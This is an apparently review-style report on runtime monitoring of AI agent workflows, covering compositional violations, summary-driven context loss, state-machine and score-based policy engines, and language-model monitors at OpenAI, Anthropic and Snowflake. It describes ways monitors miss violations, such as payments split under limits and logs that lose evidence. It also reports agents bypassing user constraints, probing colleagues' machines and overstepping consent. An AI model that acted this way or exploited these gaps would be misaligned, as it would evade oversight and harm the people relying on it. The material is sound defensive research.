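*Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, a post from the research consultancy Forrester, describes similar cases. In one, an agent retrieves 200 customer records through separate, permitted queries and compiles a database that no individual user may export. In another, company policy allows one message per customer per day, and five agents each send one message to the same customer on the same day. Each agent stays within the limit, so a monitor has to count messages per customer rather than per agent.

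In an example from Forrester, a policy caps each transaction at $1,000, and an agent makes a $5,000 payment as five transfers of $1,000. The policy as written permits this. A company that wants to limit the whole payment has to state that limit in the policy and specify which transfers belong together. Forrester describes one approach that ties the process to the invoice number and allows only one process per invoice. This approach doesn't require analyzing what the agent intended.

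### Context collapse

*Context collapse* happens when a series of summaries removes the facts a decision should be based on. In one example, an underwriter must review every account that the workflow flags. The original submission contains five relevant facts: an ambiguous business classification, an unverified sprinkler certificate, a large past loss under investigation, a gap in earlier insurance cover, and pending litigation. The full submission supports referring the account.

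The first summary omits the sprinkler certificate. The second omits the gap in cover and the litigation, and gives the loss as "$180K" without the words "under investigation". The last keeps only the ambiguous classification. The underwriter reads it carefully and accepts the account.

Each summary passed its check because the checker compared it only with the document just before it, not with the original submission. A more sceptical underwriter would not have helped, because the summaries had already left out the relevant facts. The fix is to keep the submission and derive the decision from it again before the insurer accepts the risk. Kurady and colleagues concede that this can cost nearly as much as making the decision without automation.

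Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this mechanism in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. They had language models compress 300 sections of company filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged whether each text was good, neutral or bad news for investors. With an ordinary prompt, compression changed the judgement in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when the same models reread the full text. Caveats, comparisons and other qualifying facts fell from 25% of the content to 9%.

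Those omissions seem to explain part of the effect. When the researchers put missing qualifiers back, the original judgement returned in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts. Asking the compressing model to preserve qualifiers also lowered the rate of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%.

This work is weaker support than Kurady and colleagues suggest when they cite it for the claim that longer summaries barely reduce the problem. Lee and colleagues tested summaries of 5 to 40 bullet points on 150 documents with one judging model. Across those lengths, the model's judgements changed much more often than they did on rereading. The study also compressed each document only once, whereas context collapse involves repeated compression, and models rather than people made the decisions.

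### When the summary drops the rule

A summary can also remove the rule that the agent is supposed to follow. When an agent's history approaches the limit of what its model can read, the surrounding software often replaces the history with a summary, which is called *compaction*. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on e-mail to outside addresses. None of the models broke the rules when the full history was available, but after compaction they broke them in 30% of runs. Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, so the rate may be lower with a looser limit.

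Real coding sessions show the same kind of loss. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 user instructions from 44 sessions and found that the next summary omitted 19% of them. Summaries omitted 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch, but only 6.2% of those about features to build. They did not measure how often the agent then broke an omitted instruction.

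This failure is easier to fix than context collapse because a single step visibly breaks the rule. A check that runs outside the agent and still includes the ban on external e-mail can stop the message without any information about earlier steps. In a smaller test by Chen, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved.

### An information barrier between two agents

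Financial institutions use *information barriers* to keep confidential knowledge of pending deals from people who trade. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an advisory agent and a trading agent work on opposite sides of such a barrier. The advisory agent reads data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. If the reply contains information related to the deal, the advisory agent then holds that information together with the restricted data, even though neither agent broke a rule by itself.

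The trading agent's trajectory contains only a request and an ordinary reply. The advisory agent's trajectory contains a permitted read, a handover and some text, but may not show which data the trading agent used to write that text. So an auditor needs both trajectories and the link between them.

Kaptein and colleagues propose a record, shared across all agents, of which agents have accessed data from each side. Before an agent takes a step that involves one side, the monitor checks whether that agent already holds data from the other. The record can lag behind when agents work at the same time, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss violations when many do so. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing such a system.

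### What does a monitor have to remember?

A check that runs before each purchase can enforce the limit in the purchasing example if it keeps the day's total. It will stop the third purchase because $180 + $90 exceeds $250. Kurady and colleagues would call this a trace-level monitor, since its verdict depends on earlier steps. Under that definition, their general claim is true but amounts to little more than the fact that a check with no record of earlier steps cannot enforce a rule that depends on them. A more useful question is how much history each rule requires.

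A record of the past is sufficient for a rule if any two histories that produce the same record always call for the same verdicts afterwards. By that test, the examples need very different amounts of memory:

| Case | Record that suffices |
|---|---|
| Quarterly report | Whether an agent has read restricted data, and whether a person has since approved the message |
| Threshold laundering | The account's current total |
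| Cumulative sum violation | One running total for each buyer and day |
| Information barrier | Which sides' data each agent has received |
| Authority creep | Every original exception, with its evidence and the reason for removing it |
| Context collapse | The original submission |

A policy engine can keep the first four as a few values that it updates at each step. *Agenra* (2026) describes such a monitor, which compares each proposed call with its records of earlier calls. This can add very little time. In *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), each additional fact about the past added about 19 nanoseconds to a file operation that took 1,318 nanoseconds without monitoring.

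Spending limits are harder to enforce when agents delegate, because each agent could otherwise spend the full allowance. *Concordat* (2026) describes agent-session software that prevents this by splitting the budget. If an orchestrator with $250 gives another agent $100, the orchestrator keeps only $150. An early version let an agent increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative amount.

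Rules can require a step as well as forbid one. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tracks which required steps remain open across a conversation and guides the agent through them. This raised the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts by an average of 20 percentage points. Because the system both tracks the steps and guides the agent, the gain does not show how much the tracking contributes alone.

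For some rules, an auditor can do about as well with a short record as with the full log. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) compared the two on 192 runs of calendar tasks, measuring the probability that the auditing model scores a violating run higher than a compliant one. This was 0.792 with the full log of tool use, 0.770 with a compact ledger, and 0.814 after training for the ledger. The result is encouraging for rules about recorded actions, but it doesn't extend to context collapse, where nobody knows in advance which facts the decision will need.

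A record that is too coarse leads to unnecessary blocking. *Tether* (2026) monitors an agent's requests to the operating system. If a search tool such as grep opens secret files while scanning a folder, Tether treats the agent as having read them and blocks further actions. An information barrier could have the same problem if every message from an informed agent marked its recipient as "informed", because the mark would soon spread to agents that had received nothing confidential.

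Labelling the data itself can make the record more precise. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of software that condenses an agent's long-term memory. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the software kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

### When recomputing fails

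Recomputing a value from source records only works if those records still exist. Kurady and colleagues write that if an agent deletes an exception instead of marking it as resolved, no later check can recover it. Information missing from the log is lost in the same way. A violation can also depend on facts that were never in the text available to the agent. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) presents test cases of this kind, and a monitor working from the same text would miss the violation too.

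Subjective criteria also limit monitoring. Recounting material exceptions requires deciding whether the floor-area discrepancy matters. If the workflow and the monitor both use language models with similar training, they may make the same mistake, and the monitor will then confirm it. Kurady and colleagues therefore want the monitor's interpretation to be independent and based on the policy's text. Even then, people can disagree if the policy doesn't define "material".

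Totals also depend on matching records to the right person or company. If the purchasing system treats one buyer as two people, it may record $180 under one name and $90 under the other, and neither total reaches $250. Counting the same loss twice causes false alarms. If an account has $200,000 of losses, including a $75,000 loss that two documents list under different claim numbers, a recount that treats the two entries as separate losses gives $275,000, and the account is referred unnecessarily.

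### How common are these violations?

No published study appears to have measured how often compositional violations occur in companies' workflows. Kurady and colleagues give no frequency, and we can't estimate one from the available test sets because researchers chose which scenarios to include. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), for example, contains 160 attack scenarios and 40 legitimate ones, in which the relevant facts are spread across agents, tools and time.

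*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 real incidents in which agents overran their budgets, which shows that cumulative limits fail in practice. It doesn't give the number of runs those incidents came from, so we can't calculate how often such failures occur. The 31.5% from Lee and colleagues is the rate at which investment judgements changed after severe compression, and no policy was involved.

A company that has kept its source records could estimate its own rate by taking a random sample of finished runs that passed every step-level check, recomputing the totals and counts, and asking people to review the discrepancies. An insurer checking its loss limits could start with a few hundred old accounts, which would take little work. Context collapse would take much more work to measure, because underwriters would have to read the original submissions and decide the cases again without seeing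 the summaries.

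## How are written rules checked while the agents are running?

A program needs to remember only a few facts to check the rule about the quarterly report, so it can use a *finite-state machine*. The machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and a table lists which state each event leads to. The events that matter here are an agent receiving restricted data, a person approving a message, and an agent proposing to send a message outside the company.

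### The e-mail rule, step by step

| Current state | Agent receives restricted data | Person approves a message | Agent proposes to send a message outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (no agent has read restricted data) | Restricted | Clear | Clear, and the message may go |
| Restricted (an agent has read restricted data, with no approval since) | Restricted | Approved | Violation |
| Approved (a person has since approved a message) | Restricted | Approved | Restricted if it is the approved message, otherwise Violation |
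| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

All other events leave the state unchanged. The run starts in Clear, and the handovers and the web search at *s*₁ to *s*₃ keep it there. At *s*₄ the ledger returns a table labelled "restricted", so the machine moves to Restricted. It stays there while the orchestrator writes the report at *s*₅ and hands it over at *s*₆. At *s*₇ the mail agent proposes an e-mail to an outside address, which moves the machine to Violation. If a manager had approved the e-mail after *s*₆, the machine would have been in Approved and the e-mail could have gone out.

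Only the output of *s*₄ shows that the data was restricted, so the monitor has to update the state after that query, but it has to check *s*₇ before the tool runs.

Writing the table also settles points that are easy to miss in prose. If the finance agent queries the ledger again after the approval, the machine returns to Restricted, because the rule requires an approval between the read and the e-mail. The monitor must also compare the proposed e-mail with the text and recipients in the approval record.

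All the agents in a run need to share one state machine. If each agent had its own, the finance agent's would move to Restricted while the mail agent's stayed in Clear, and the e-mail would go out.

### Which rules can a monitor enforce by stopping a run?

Checking rules while a program runs is a much older idea than language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider drew a two-state machine for the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. He asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it only observes a program's steps and ends the program when the next step would break the rule.

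He showed that such a rule must meet three conditions. The verdict on a run must depend on that run alone, no later step may repair a violation, and every violation must become apparent after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which state that some bad thing never happens. The e-mail rule is a safety property because nothing can undo sending the message.

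The narrower rule that no restricted information may leave the company is not a safety property. The e-mail reveals something about revenue only if different revenue would have changed its text, and the run contains only one version. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter rule that guarantees there are none. The e-mail rule is one such stricter rule.

Rules that require something to happen raise another problem. One of Schneider's examples forbids runs in which a customer pays for a service and the seller never provides it. After the payment, the monitor cannot yet tell whether the run will break the rule, because the seller may still deliver. Stopping the run then would cause the violation that the monitor should prevent.

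While agents are running, it is normal for a monitor to have no verdict yet on some rules. If a rule forbids a step, the monitor can report a violation as soon as the step occurs, but it can confirm compliance only when the run ends, because the agents could still take that step later. If a rule requires a step, the monitor can confirm compliance as soon as the step occurs, but unless the rule sets a deadline, it can't report a violation until the run ends.

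A deadline lets the monitor report a violation earlier. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses a state machine that stays idle until an obligation arises, then starts a countdown. The machine returns to idle if the required response comes in time and moves permanently to a violation state if the countdown runs out.

Detecting a missed deadline is easier than preventing one. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three minutes after a failure, because it can block the logins, but it cannot enforce a rule that every request receives a response within three minutes, because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program.

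*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for monitoring agents, gives the example of a bank transfer. When an agent starts the transfer, a machine waits up to 60 seconds for a manager's approval and may report a violation if none arrives. If the transfer has already gone through, the report comes too late to stop it. The company can prevent the violation by changing the rule so that the transfer waits for the approval.

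A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than stop a run. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) summarises work on *edit automata*, which can also suppress, replace or insert actions. Such a monitor could hold back the customer's payment until after delivery, provided the seller is willing to deliver first. But edit automata with a finite number of states can enforce only some of the rules that finite-state machines can describe.

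### A score for each proposed action

The e-mail machine gives a yes or a no. Kaptein and colleagues propose a more general form, in which each policy *j* is a function that returns a number between 0 and 1:

π*ⱼ*(*A*, *P*ᵢ, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The number is the probability that carrying out the proposed action would violate the policy. The inputs for the e-mail at *s*₇ would be:

| Input | Meaning | Value for the e-mail |
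|---|---|---|
| *A* | The agent, with its registered purpose, owner, risk class and tools | The mail agent |
| *P*ᵢ | The steps completed so far | The handover from the orchestrator and anything the mail agent has done since |
| *s*\* | The proposed action, with its type and input but no output yet | Send the report to twelve addresses |
| Σ | Facts that the policy engine keeps across all agents | An agent working on this task has read restricted data |

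Σ is essential here because the finance agent, not the mail agent, queried the ledger. Kaptein and colleagues say that how much of one agent's path should pass to another is an open problem. They would pass on at least the highest sensitivity level of the data read and any information barriers involved.

Each policy function must be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs gets the same score. Ordinary access permissions are policies that use only the agent and the type of action. Other policies use more of the inputs. One returns 1 if an agent would access personal data before a step has checked for such data. Another returns a score that rises steadily with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum. A third applies to anything sent outside, and divides the highest sensitivity of the data read so far by the top of the scale. For example, if the most sensitive data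 read so far is a ledger rated 3 on a scale with a maximum of 4, an e-mail sent outside scores 0.75.

The engine keeps a compact record of a run, called a *state vector*, with values such as the highest sensitivity so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. Kaptein and colleagues say that this record loses no information needed to check their example policies. It would not be enough for the e-mail rule, because the vector is the same whether approval comes before or after a ledger query, and the rule permits the e-mail only if approval comes after. The vector would have to record whether the approval came after the latest restricted read and which message it covered.

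### Are the combined score and the risk budget sound?

Several policies can apply to the same action, and the engine combines their scores into

*v*ᵢ = 1 − ∏*ⱼ* (1 − π*ⱼ*).

If three policies return 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the combined score is

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 1 − 0.504 = 0.496.

Kaptein and colleagues interpret this as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. That is correct only if violations are independent and the individual scores are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 30% of actions scoring 0.3 are violations.

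Violations are unlikely to be independent when several policies respond to the same ledger query. The true probability of at least one violation is 0.3 if the first two occur only when the third does, and 0.6 if no two can occur together. Calibrated scores alone therefore show only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.6. Assuming independence, entering the same policy twice would raise a score of 0.3 to 0.51, even though the action is no more dangerous.

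The example scores are not calibrated either. A sensitivity of 3 out of 4 does not mean that three quarters of such e-mails break a rule, and a run that has used half its permitted steps does not have a 50% chance of being in violation. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem, since it needs many runs in which people have marked the real violations. For now, their product at Kyvvu uses the scores as indicators of severity. That is reasonable, but it means the combined score can't be interpreted as a probability.

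They also define a *risk budget* for all the organisation's agents together. The organisation should get as much useful work done as it can while keeping

E[∑ *v*\_T] ≤ *B*,

where *v*\_T is the combined score at a task's last step and the sum runs over all tasks. In their reading, *B* = 0.1 means that the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 policy-violating tasks completing at any moment.

The budget can miss violations because it counts only the last step of each task. Suppose the e-mail scores 0.75, the engine lets it through with a warning, and the orchestrator then tells the analyst that the report has gone out. That last message sends nothing outside the company, so it can score 0. The task then adds nothing to the total, even though the e-mail broke the rule.

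Taken literally, the definition also has the opposite fault. A task that the engine terminates keeps the score of the step at which it stopped, so a violation the engine prevented can use up more of the budget than one it allowed. A company could avoid both faults by counting the highest score of any action that ran. The e-mail machine avoids the first fault because no later event leads out of its Violation state.

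Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Their functions are a clear way to write down what a rule depends on, but there is no evidence yet that the budget would keep violations near the chosen level.

### AgentSpec and its tests

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents and tests a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers a check of whether the recipient is a verified family member, and if not, the software asks the user. Other responses include stopping the agent, carrying out a set action, and asking the model to reconsider. The software can intervene before an action, after its result, and when the agent finishes.

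For the quarterly report, the trigger would be the e-mail tool, and the check would test for an outside address, an earlier restricted read and a missing approval. AgentSpec has no words for "before" or "since", so a programmer would have to write the tests of earlier steps as an ordinary function.

The first test of AgentSpec gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. Wang and colleagues state that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. According to their table, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if two categories are excluded because the researchers found that the agent's code in them lacked the intended flaw. The researchers also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

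In simulated household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous action in ten categories, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. In eight simulated driving scenarios, every run with the rules complied with traffic law. The researchers had written the rules for these known risks, so the results show that suitable rules work, but provide less evidence about risks that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

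### MI9's detection results

MI9 checks sequences more directly, using machines that respond to the order of events and the time between them, usually in patterns of fewer than ten events. Wang, Singhal and their co-authors, who worked in model risk management at the bank Barclays, compared MI9 with two combinations of existing software that both used Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. One took its data from OpenTelemetry and the other from LangSmith, a tracing product.

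| Result on 1,033 synthetic scenarios | MI9 | With OpenTelemetry | With LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Violations with an earlier warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
| Attempts blocked | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

MI9 detected almost every violation but stopped fewer than three in five attempts. These figures are weak evidence even for detection, because Google's Gemini models generated the scenarios, wrote the logs and judged the results. The test appears to have measured a language model's predictions of what each system would record, rather than logs from working software.

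The reported false positive rate of 0.0121% is the number of false alarms divided by the number of detections, so it does not show how many compliant runs MI9 would interrupt. A company would learn more from the share of the test's 362 scenarios without an attack that raised an alarm.

Events that arrive late can cause false alarms in MI9 when a rule requires approval, although Wang and colleagues claim that they can only make it miss violations. If a manager approves a transfer in time but the record of the approval arrives late, MI9 will report a violation that did not happen.

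The paper also describes separate machines for each agent. That design would miss the quarterly-report violation unless the software shared the ledger event with the mail agent's machine. Identifying the machine by the run instead of the agent would be simpler.

### Predicting a violation

A monitor may be able to warn that a run is heading for a violation even when every step so far has been permitted. ProbGuard does this by learning from recorded runs. It describes each moment of a run with a few yes-or-no facts, counts how often one combination of facts follows another, and uses these counts to estimate the chance that the run will never reach a forbidden state. It intervenes when that chance falls below a chosen threshold.

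The quarterly report can illustrate the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a run is in Restricted and the distribution list contains an outside address. In past runs, the next step left this situation unchanged 60% of the time and sent an unapproved e-mail 10% of the time. In the other 30%, a person gave approval or the run ended without an e-mail. Ignoring any risk after an approval, the probability *x* of an eventual violation satisfies

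*x* = 0.6*x* + 0.1,

so *x* = 0.25. The chance of staying compliant is 75%. With a threshold of 0.9 the monitor would intervene while the orchestrator was still writing the report, but with a threshold of 0.7 it would wait.

Wang and Wei tested the method on simulated driving, controlled by neural networks and hand-written code, and on simulated household tasks, controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini. In the driving tests, the monitor warned before every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its average warning time across seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, with three scenarios under a second. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also flagged every safe drive.

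The household results show the same trade-off:

| Response to a predicted violation | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent and let it reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

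Stopping runs at the strictest threshold reduced unsafe outcomes by 94% and completed tasks by 82%. Stopping runs at random would reduce both by equal proportions, so at this setting the predictions did not separate good runs from bad ones very well. Warning the agent instead worked better, with 65% fewer unsafe outcomes and 20% fewer completed tasks. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the agent correcting itself.

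ProbGuard's probabilities are rough because the researchers recorded only 30 runs for each scenario or task. They calculated that an estimate within 0.1 of the model's true value, with 95% confidence, needs 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the facts in the current state. If those facts omit whether a manager has approved the e-mail, the monitor gives the same forecast either way, and more recordings will not help. A new model or prompt can also make the old counts misleading, because ProbGuard does not update them during use.

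A predicted violation is also a weaker reason to interrupt a run than an actual one. When the monitor holds back the analyst's report, the analyst has not broken any rule and may be about to ask the manager for approval.

### How much time does checking add?

Simple checks add little delay. AgentSpec took an average of 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate the conditions for coding tasks, which took an average of 25.4 seconds to run. For household tasks, it took 1.11 milliseconds, compared with an average run time of 9.82 seconds.

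Prediction takes longer. In the household tests, ProbGuard needed about 430 milliseconds per decision when it calculated the probability afresh. Calculating the probabilities in advance cut this to 5–8 milliseconds for small models and less than 50 milliseconds for models with 32 states. But each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Five facts give up to 32 states and twenty can give more than a million, so the method suits rules that depend on few facts.

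These measurements exclude the wait when a rule requires a decision from a person or a language model. That wait can be far longer than the check itself, so cutting unnecessary requests for decisions can save more time than making the rule engine faster.

### When rules conflict

Rules that only forbid steps are easy to combine. Schneider showed that several monitors, each able to stop a run, enforce all their rules at once, so adding a monitor never makes a run violate another monitor's rule. But the combined rules may leave no permitted way to complete the task.

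A true conflict arises when one rule requires what another forbids. Suppose the company must e-mail the quarterly report to an outside lender by five o'clock, but the only manager who can approve the e-mail is away. The company will miss the deadline unless it breaks the e-mail rule by sending the report without approval. A monitor can resolve this only if the company has decided which rule takes precedence or who else can approve the e-mail.

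Scores can create conflicts that are harder to see. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. An engine that blocks actions above 0.5 would block this action even though each policy's score is low. Two example policies from Kaptein and colleagues also conflict. One requires approval before a high-risk agent acts outside the company, but the other scores the sending of sensitive data outside the company without considering approval. If the data has the highest sensitivity, the second policy returns 1 even after a manager has approved the e-mail, so the combined score is also 1.

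The implemented systems handle overlapping rules differently. MI9 uses priorities when several patterns apply to the same agent. AgentSpec applies the response of every triggered rule but does not define an order among the rules, which could matter if one changes the action and another asks the user to approve it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new policies without enforcement and logging what the policies would have done. They add that large sets of policies will need tools for finding such interactions, and that no such tools exist yet.

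### From a policy document to a checkable rule

Someone has to turn the company's written policies into triggers and conditions. Wang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's o1 model could do this. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, along with three sample rules. Except for driving, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples. The resulting rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

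For household tasks, 95.56% of the cases that the rules flagged were really unsafe, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the unsafe cases. (The paper elsewhere gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases caught, which is inconsistent with the second figure.)

Some generated rules were too narrow. A rule protecting important configuration files covered only the files named in the examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. When the model was told not to "pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", it banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Newer models may write better code, but they would still have to guess which results the instruction was meant to prevent.

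The e-mail rule needs similar decisions, such as whether a shared folder that the consultancy can open counts as "outside" and whether a chart based on the ledger counts as "restricted data". The company also has to list every tool that can send something out. If it later gives the agents a calendar tool that can attach files to invitations but doesn't add it to the list, the machine will not check those files.

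Kaptein and colleagues suggest templates in which a compliance officer chooses details such as the action that needs approval and the agents the rule applies to. Templates avoid programming errors but can still encode the wrong rule. The example approval policy from Kaptein and colleagues accepts any approval earlier in the run, so a manager's consent to one e-mail would also count as approval for the next. Before relying on a template, the officer should test it on a few short runs with known answers, including one with the approval in the wrong place.

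When a policy uses an undefined term, such as "material", a person or a language model still has to judge each case. Kaptein and colleagues propose recording a model's judgement as a step in the run and letting a deterministic policy act on it. An auditor could then reproduce the policy engine's decision from the record, but would still have to check whether the model's judgement was right.

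## How well do language models detect violations in agent logs?

A state machine can check the e-mail rule from recorded events alone, but other rules depend on what somebody meant. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The same command would be fine if the user had clearly asked to delete the shared branches, so a rule that checks only commands can't distinguish the two cases.

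A *language-model monitor* is a language model that receives a policy and some or all of a trace, and returns a verdict. A company needs one when a policy uses words such as "authorised" or "material", whose meaning depends on the rest of the run, or when nobody foresaw the misconduct well enough to write a rule against it.

When code can check for a violation, it is usually a better choice than a language model. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked nine language models whether an assistant had given a customer somebody else's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was the wrong kind of data, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program that compared each value with a list of possible ones got every case right. The models averaged 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest models tested were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may do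 better, but the program would still cost less to run.

### From trace to verdict

Snowflake, which sells cloud software for data, describes a monitor for agent sessions in which software redacts the trace before the model reads it. The software replaces identities with aliases that stay the same throughout a session, so the model can still recognise that two steps involve the same account. If a final scan finds leftover sensitive data, the software rejects the whole session instead of sending part of it. But redaction can destroy evidence. If it turned the twelve recipients of the quarterly report into twelve aliases without marking the one outside the company, the monitor could not apply the e-mail rule.

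The software then splits long sessions into overlapping parts. If each part has 100 events and shares 20 with the next, any two events at most 20 apart appear together in at least one part, but a ledger query at event 40 and an e-mail at event 150 never do. For longer sequences like this, the monitor has to pass facts such as "restricted data read at event 40" from one part to the next, or combine the findings from all parts before it classifies the session.

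Most designs save money with a cheap first pass. In Anthropic's monitor, a model first answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. The model reads the same input again and reasons about it only if its first answer flags the action. Srikumar and Nguyen report that a similar arrangement cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1% for a different set of Anthropic classifiers, which check model outputs. The first pass can also be ordinary code. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a program collects suspicious evidence from each run, and language models then read the run with that evidence.

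A monitor may return a label or a score. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) prompts its monitor for a number from 0 to 100 and suggests treating it as the probability that the run contains something unethical. Such scores may not be calibrated, so a company has to choose its alarm threshold by testing on runs with known answers. A verdict is also hard to review without its evidence. Snowflake keeps the original event identifiers through every stage, so a reviewer can go straight from a finding to the recorded steps. For the quarterly report, a useful verdict would cite *s*₄, *s*₇ and the lack of an approval between them. Snowflake also records malformed answers and model errors as failures, because neither shows that the session was harmless.

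### What should the monitor read?

*ScopeJudge* (2026), which studies agents that do security testing, describes the range of inputs a monitoring model can receive. The smallest is the policy and the proposed tool call alone, and the largest is the agent's full transcript so far. A middle option is to have another model summarise each tool output, but the summary may omit the detail that determines whether the call violates the policy.

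Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the tool outputs. Anthropic worried that an agent's justifications might sway the classifier and that outputs might contain hostile instructions. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when it received the agent's messages and tool outputs as well. Excluding outputs would work poorly for the e-mail rule, however, because the label "restricted" appears only in the output of *s*₄. Unless the label was supplied separately, the classifier would receive a ledger query and an e-mail with nothing to connect them.

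Xu derives a limit on what any monitor can achieve with a given input. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of traces from compliant runs, *P*₁ the distribution from violating runs, and *A* the set of traces that the monitor approves. The monitor's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of run, is

½[*P*₀(*A*) + 1 − *P*₁(*A*)] = ½ + ½[*P*₀(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*)] ≤ ½ + ½TV(*P*₀, *P*₁).

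The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probability of any set of traces in compliant runs and its probability in violating runs. If TV is 0, both kinds of run produce the same traces with the same probabilities, and no monitor can beat guessing. At 0.4 the best possible score is 70%, and at 1 a perfect score is possible. TV was 1 for the blood-type leaks, so the models had all the evidence they needed but used it poorly. Better logs help only when evidence is missing, so a company whose monitor performs badly would benefit from knowing whether the logs lack evidence or the monitor fails to use it.

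### Monitoring in use at OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake

OpenAI monitors its own agents' whole trajectories. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff tried out a model built to work alone for long periods, it behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access. Its existing controls checked only single actions, so it added a monitor that follows the run as it develops and looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm.

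OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one miss, the agent, without good reason, looked around other running machines and tried to enter some that belonged to colleagues. OpenAI gives no counts or false-alarm rate, and it notes that the model may not repeat the misconduct in a rerun. It also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, although the monitoring could have missed one.

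By September 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all internal trajectories of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, including the model's reasoning, and did similar monitoring whenever outside users ran Astra with tools (*Safety overview*, 2026). In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags are not confirmed violations, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, so some of the drop could reflect weaker detection. Other alignment tests also favoured Astra, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

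Anthropic publishes error rates for its classifier, which at the time ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of an overeager agent) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

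The second pass removes most false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions that the first pass caught. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for tidier code changes but hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history.

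The miss rate also depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate on synthetic attacks designed by the outside firm Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives 81% for a stress test of 253 actions in which authorised and unauthorised targets were deliberately close together. The 81% figure is from a second-hand summary and needs some caution, but Anthropic's own account of the misses gives reason to expect difficulty with ambiguous consent.

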